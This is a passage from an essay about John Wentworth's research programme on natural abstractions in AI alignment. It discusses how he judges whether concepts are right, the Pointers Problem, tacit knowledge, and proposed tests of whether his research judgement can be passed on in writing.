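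The radio example partly supports Jenner. An engineer who promises zero correlation has promised the wrong thing, but the promise is exact enough for somebody else to find the leak. A vague promise that the device is secure would be much harder to test. Likewise, Harwood and Gillen could find the flaw in the resampling lemma from the written proof alone because Wentworth and Lorell had stated exactly what they claimed. On the other hand, Wentworth kept to his policy, publishing precise theorems with Lorell once natural latents gave him definitions he trusted. A successor can follow that policy only if they can tell when a formalism is right.

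Wentworth has given some clues about how he tells whether a concept is the right one. In the AXRP interview, he agreed that a theorem about the wrong concept tends to assume a lot and produce little. Another clue is that the right concepts fit together, as force, mass and acceleration do in F = ma. Outsiders can use the first clue, as Soares in effect did when he objected that the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem assumes the summary that needs explaining. But this clue is for judging existing theorems, and it gives little help in choosing the next definition to try.

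Wentworth relies for that on intuition from real examples, which can mislead. In the same interview he used a financial market to question the usual theory of ideal agents, in which anything nobody can exploit should behave as if it had one fixed set of preferences. Suppose the traders in a market go from holding 100 shares each of Apple and Google to holding 150 of each. They might then swap the shares one for one or two for one, depending on which traders grew richer along the way. Wentworth concluded that the theory had wrongly ignored history. He was right to notice this, but Soares later convinced him that he had drawn too strong a lesson about intelligence from markets.

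### Seeing the bottleneck

Wentworth has argued at length in writing that abstraction is the main bottleneck in alignment, but he does not expect one post to answer every reader's doubts. One of his examples is a person who plants a tree and wants it to be healthy, not just to believe that it is. If "the tree" is a latent variable in that person's model of the world, somebody has to explain how it connects to anything outside the model. He calls this the Pointers Problem.

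Wentworth expects repeated failure at problems about agents to persuade researchers where such arguments do not. In one of his own failures, he took a set of equations for how *E. coli* swims towards food and looked in them for a simple probabilistic model of the bacterium's surroundings. He could solve the problem, but the solution was extremely unstable numerically. He concluded that his definition had left out something people rely on when they think of a bacterium as an agent, perhaps that the variables in its model must correspond to real things around it. Someone else could have blamed the equations instead, or given up on treating bacteria as agents.

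If Wentworth is right, his readers mainly need experience with the problem, whereas Collins's laser builders needed contact with someone who had already succeeded. The programme would then depend less on him, because anyone could acquire the judgement by working on the same problems for long enough. Soares is some evidence for this, since he had arrived at much the same hope at MIRI before he read Wentworth's work. But the claim is hard to refute, because if someone fails at these problems and draws a different lesson, Wentworth can always reply that they haven't failed enough yet.

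### Teaching judgement in writing

Wentworth has tried to pass on his judgement through posts on research method, exercises for readers, and mentoring students in person. He often refers to the post *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring*. He thinks its title describes what normally happens in any field without a strong theory, and uses it to explain why running more experiments won't necessarily correct a mistaken idea.

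A little evidence suggests that such writing works. One reader thanked Wentworth for the 2023 version of *The Plan* because it had helped them begin to understand what people in this area work on. This shows that the post can introduce someone to the field, but not that it improved their judgement.

The reader of the 2025 update to *The Plan* who called the theory "probably basically useless" also praised Wentworth's posts on measurement and on science in a world with many variables, and agreed with him that researchers have to find the right ontology. During a five-month project on language and orcas, this reader tried to sort human abstractions into types, and came to think that researchers should study particular words in great detail before they generalise. So the reader took the principle from Wentworth's writing but applied it to a different problem. Wentworth's exercises could provide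 better evidence than readers' praise if someone published how people's answers changed with practice.

### Testing what remains tacit

One way to test how much of his judgement Wentworth has written down is to see whether outsiders choose the same next problem as he does. In 2023 they partly did, since Wentworth was already working on two of the gaps Chan, Lang and Jenner identified (finite systems and the representation of abstractions).

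*Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* also proposed an experiment on images of handwritten digits. A researcher would look for the smallest latent that makes an image's 784 pixels nearly independent, then check whether it records the digit and the style of the handwriting. The researcher would also repeatedly redraw the image pixel by pixel to see whether the same information survived. Wentworth loved these ideas and said his own unpublished experiments had a similar flavour. But the overview's three writers had already discussed the research with him, so some of the agreement may have come from those conversations.

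Readers of the 2025 update to *The Plan* agreed with Wentworth less. Some preferred to work on how networks learn by small local steps, or on the meanings of particular words. One took up his question about string diagrams and suggested that they are a minimal way to show both how information passes through time and which things don't influence each other. That reader planned to discuss the details with him later, so the fullest version of the idea may end up in another private conversation.

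In a properly controlled test, Wentworth and Lorell would seal a list of three problems before their next yearly post, chosen from a pool of 20 that includes problems from other research programmes. Researchers who had read the published work but never spoken to the pair would then choose three from the same pool. Someone choosing at random would have a 40% chance of matching at least one problem and less than a 5% chance of matching two or more. Former students of Wentworth could take the same test, as could mathematicians who had read the theorems but not the posts on method. If the students matched the list much more often than the readers did, conversation probably conveys something that the posts leave out.

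A failure to match would be harder to interpret. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*, Collins says work like his led to a better understanding of what tacit knowledge implies for replication as a test. If a second laboratory can't repeat a result, the result may be wrong, or the laboratory may lack the skill. Laser builders can check their skill by switching the laser on. But an outsider who chooses a different problem from Wentworth may have better or worse judgement than he does, and it could take years to see which choice was more productive.

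The four descriptions of a rigid object would make a quicker test. Outsiders could write down where each of several proposed definitions of abstraction fails, while Wentworth and Lorell did the same separately. Any disagreement would be specific enough to argue about, and the pair's answers would give other researchers a standard for judging definitions, which they currently lack.
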